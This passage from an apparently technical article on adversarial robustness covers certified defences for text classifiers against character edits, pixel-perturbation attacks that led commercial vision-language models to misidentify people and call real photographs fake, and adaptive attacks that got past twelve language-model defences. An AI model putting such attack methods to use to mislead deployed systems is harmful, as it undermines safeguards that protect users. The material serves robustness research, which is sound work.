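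(score gap) / G edits, rounded down.

If the gap is 2.7 and G is 1.2, the result is 2.25, so two edits cannot make the model predict that rival class. The smallest result over all rival classes is the certified radius.

On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, Abad Rocamora and colleagues' classifier was 74.8% accurate and certified 38.8% of the articles against one edit and 13.9% against two. Each certificate took a single run of the classifier, and the method was at least 10,000 times faster than existing ones. They used convolutional networks, though, and leave more complex models to future work. For transformers, they cite earlier methods that verify resistance to replacing words with synonyms but cannot handle insertions or deletions.

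*RS-Del* (2023) adapts randomized smoothing to text edits. It classifies many copies of a text, each with characters deleted at random, and takes a majority vote. If each character is deleted with probability p, all r edited characters are deleted with probability pʳ, and the edits make no difference in those copies. The original class's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If p = 90% and the class starts with 95% of the votes, it keeps its majority after any five edits. However, the classifier then gets only about a tenth of the text, and the guarantee is probabilistic.

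Edit distance is also an imperfect measure of how much a text's meaning changes. Replacing one letter turns "the film is now funny" into "the film is not funny", so a good classifier's output should sometimes change after a single edit. A paraphrase may change most of the characters but keep the meaning.

### Images that mislead deployed models

Vision-language models accept images, so attackers can again use small pixel changes. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues fooled commercial models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. They computed the changes on public image encoders, mostly within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

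One test used photographs of ten public figures, each altered so that the encoders would see it as similar to another of the ten. Four models named the intended wrong person in 22% to 54% of 90 images. They failed to name the right person in 84% to 96%, although a model may fail to recognise a face for other reasons. In another test, six models judged altered photographs of well-documented historical events to be fake in 37.5% to 100% of attempts. Images with prominent text were harder to use, and some needed four times the budget.

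The sensitivity account applies fairly directly here, because an encoder maps pixels to a vector and a small change to the pixels moves that vector a long way. But even a modest slope can produce a large movement. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of 8/255 to every value has an ℓ2 length of about 12.2. The encoders compare images by the directions of their vectors, so we can scale every vector to length 1, which puts any two at most 2 apart. An average slope of 2/12.2, or about 0.16, could then turn any vector into any other. Even a 1-Lipschitz encoder might be easy to fool with changes of this size. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the attacks succeeded, not the models' slopes or margins, so their results don't test this explanation.

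### Prompts that mislead language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past all 12 recent language-model defences they tested, most of them more than 90% of the time.

It is much less clear that sensitivity explains these failures. A harmful prompt can differ from a harmless one in most of its words, so the model may be responding to a large change in a way its designers did not want. A certificate against edits of one or two characters would not cover such a prompt, and a smoother model might give the same bad answer more consistently.

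To test the account, researchers would first need a distance between prompts that reflects what an attacker can change. They could then check whether models with smaller slopes relative to their margins are harder to mislead. The existing measurements of attention layers and bounds on small language models do not include this comparison.
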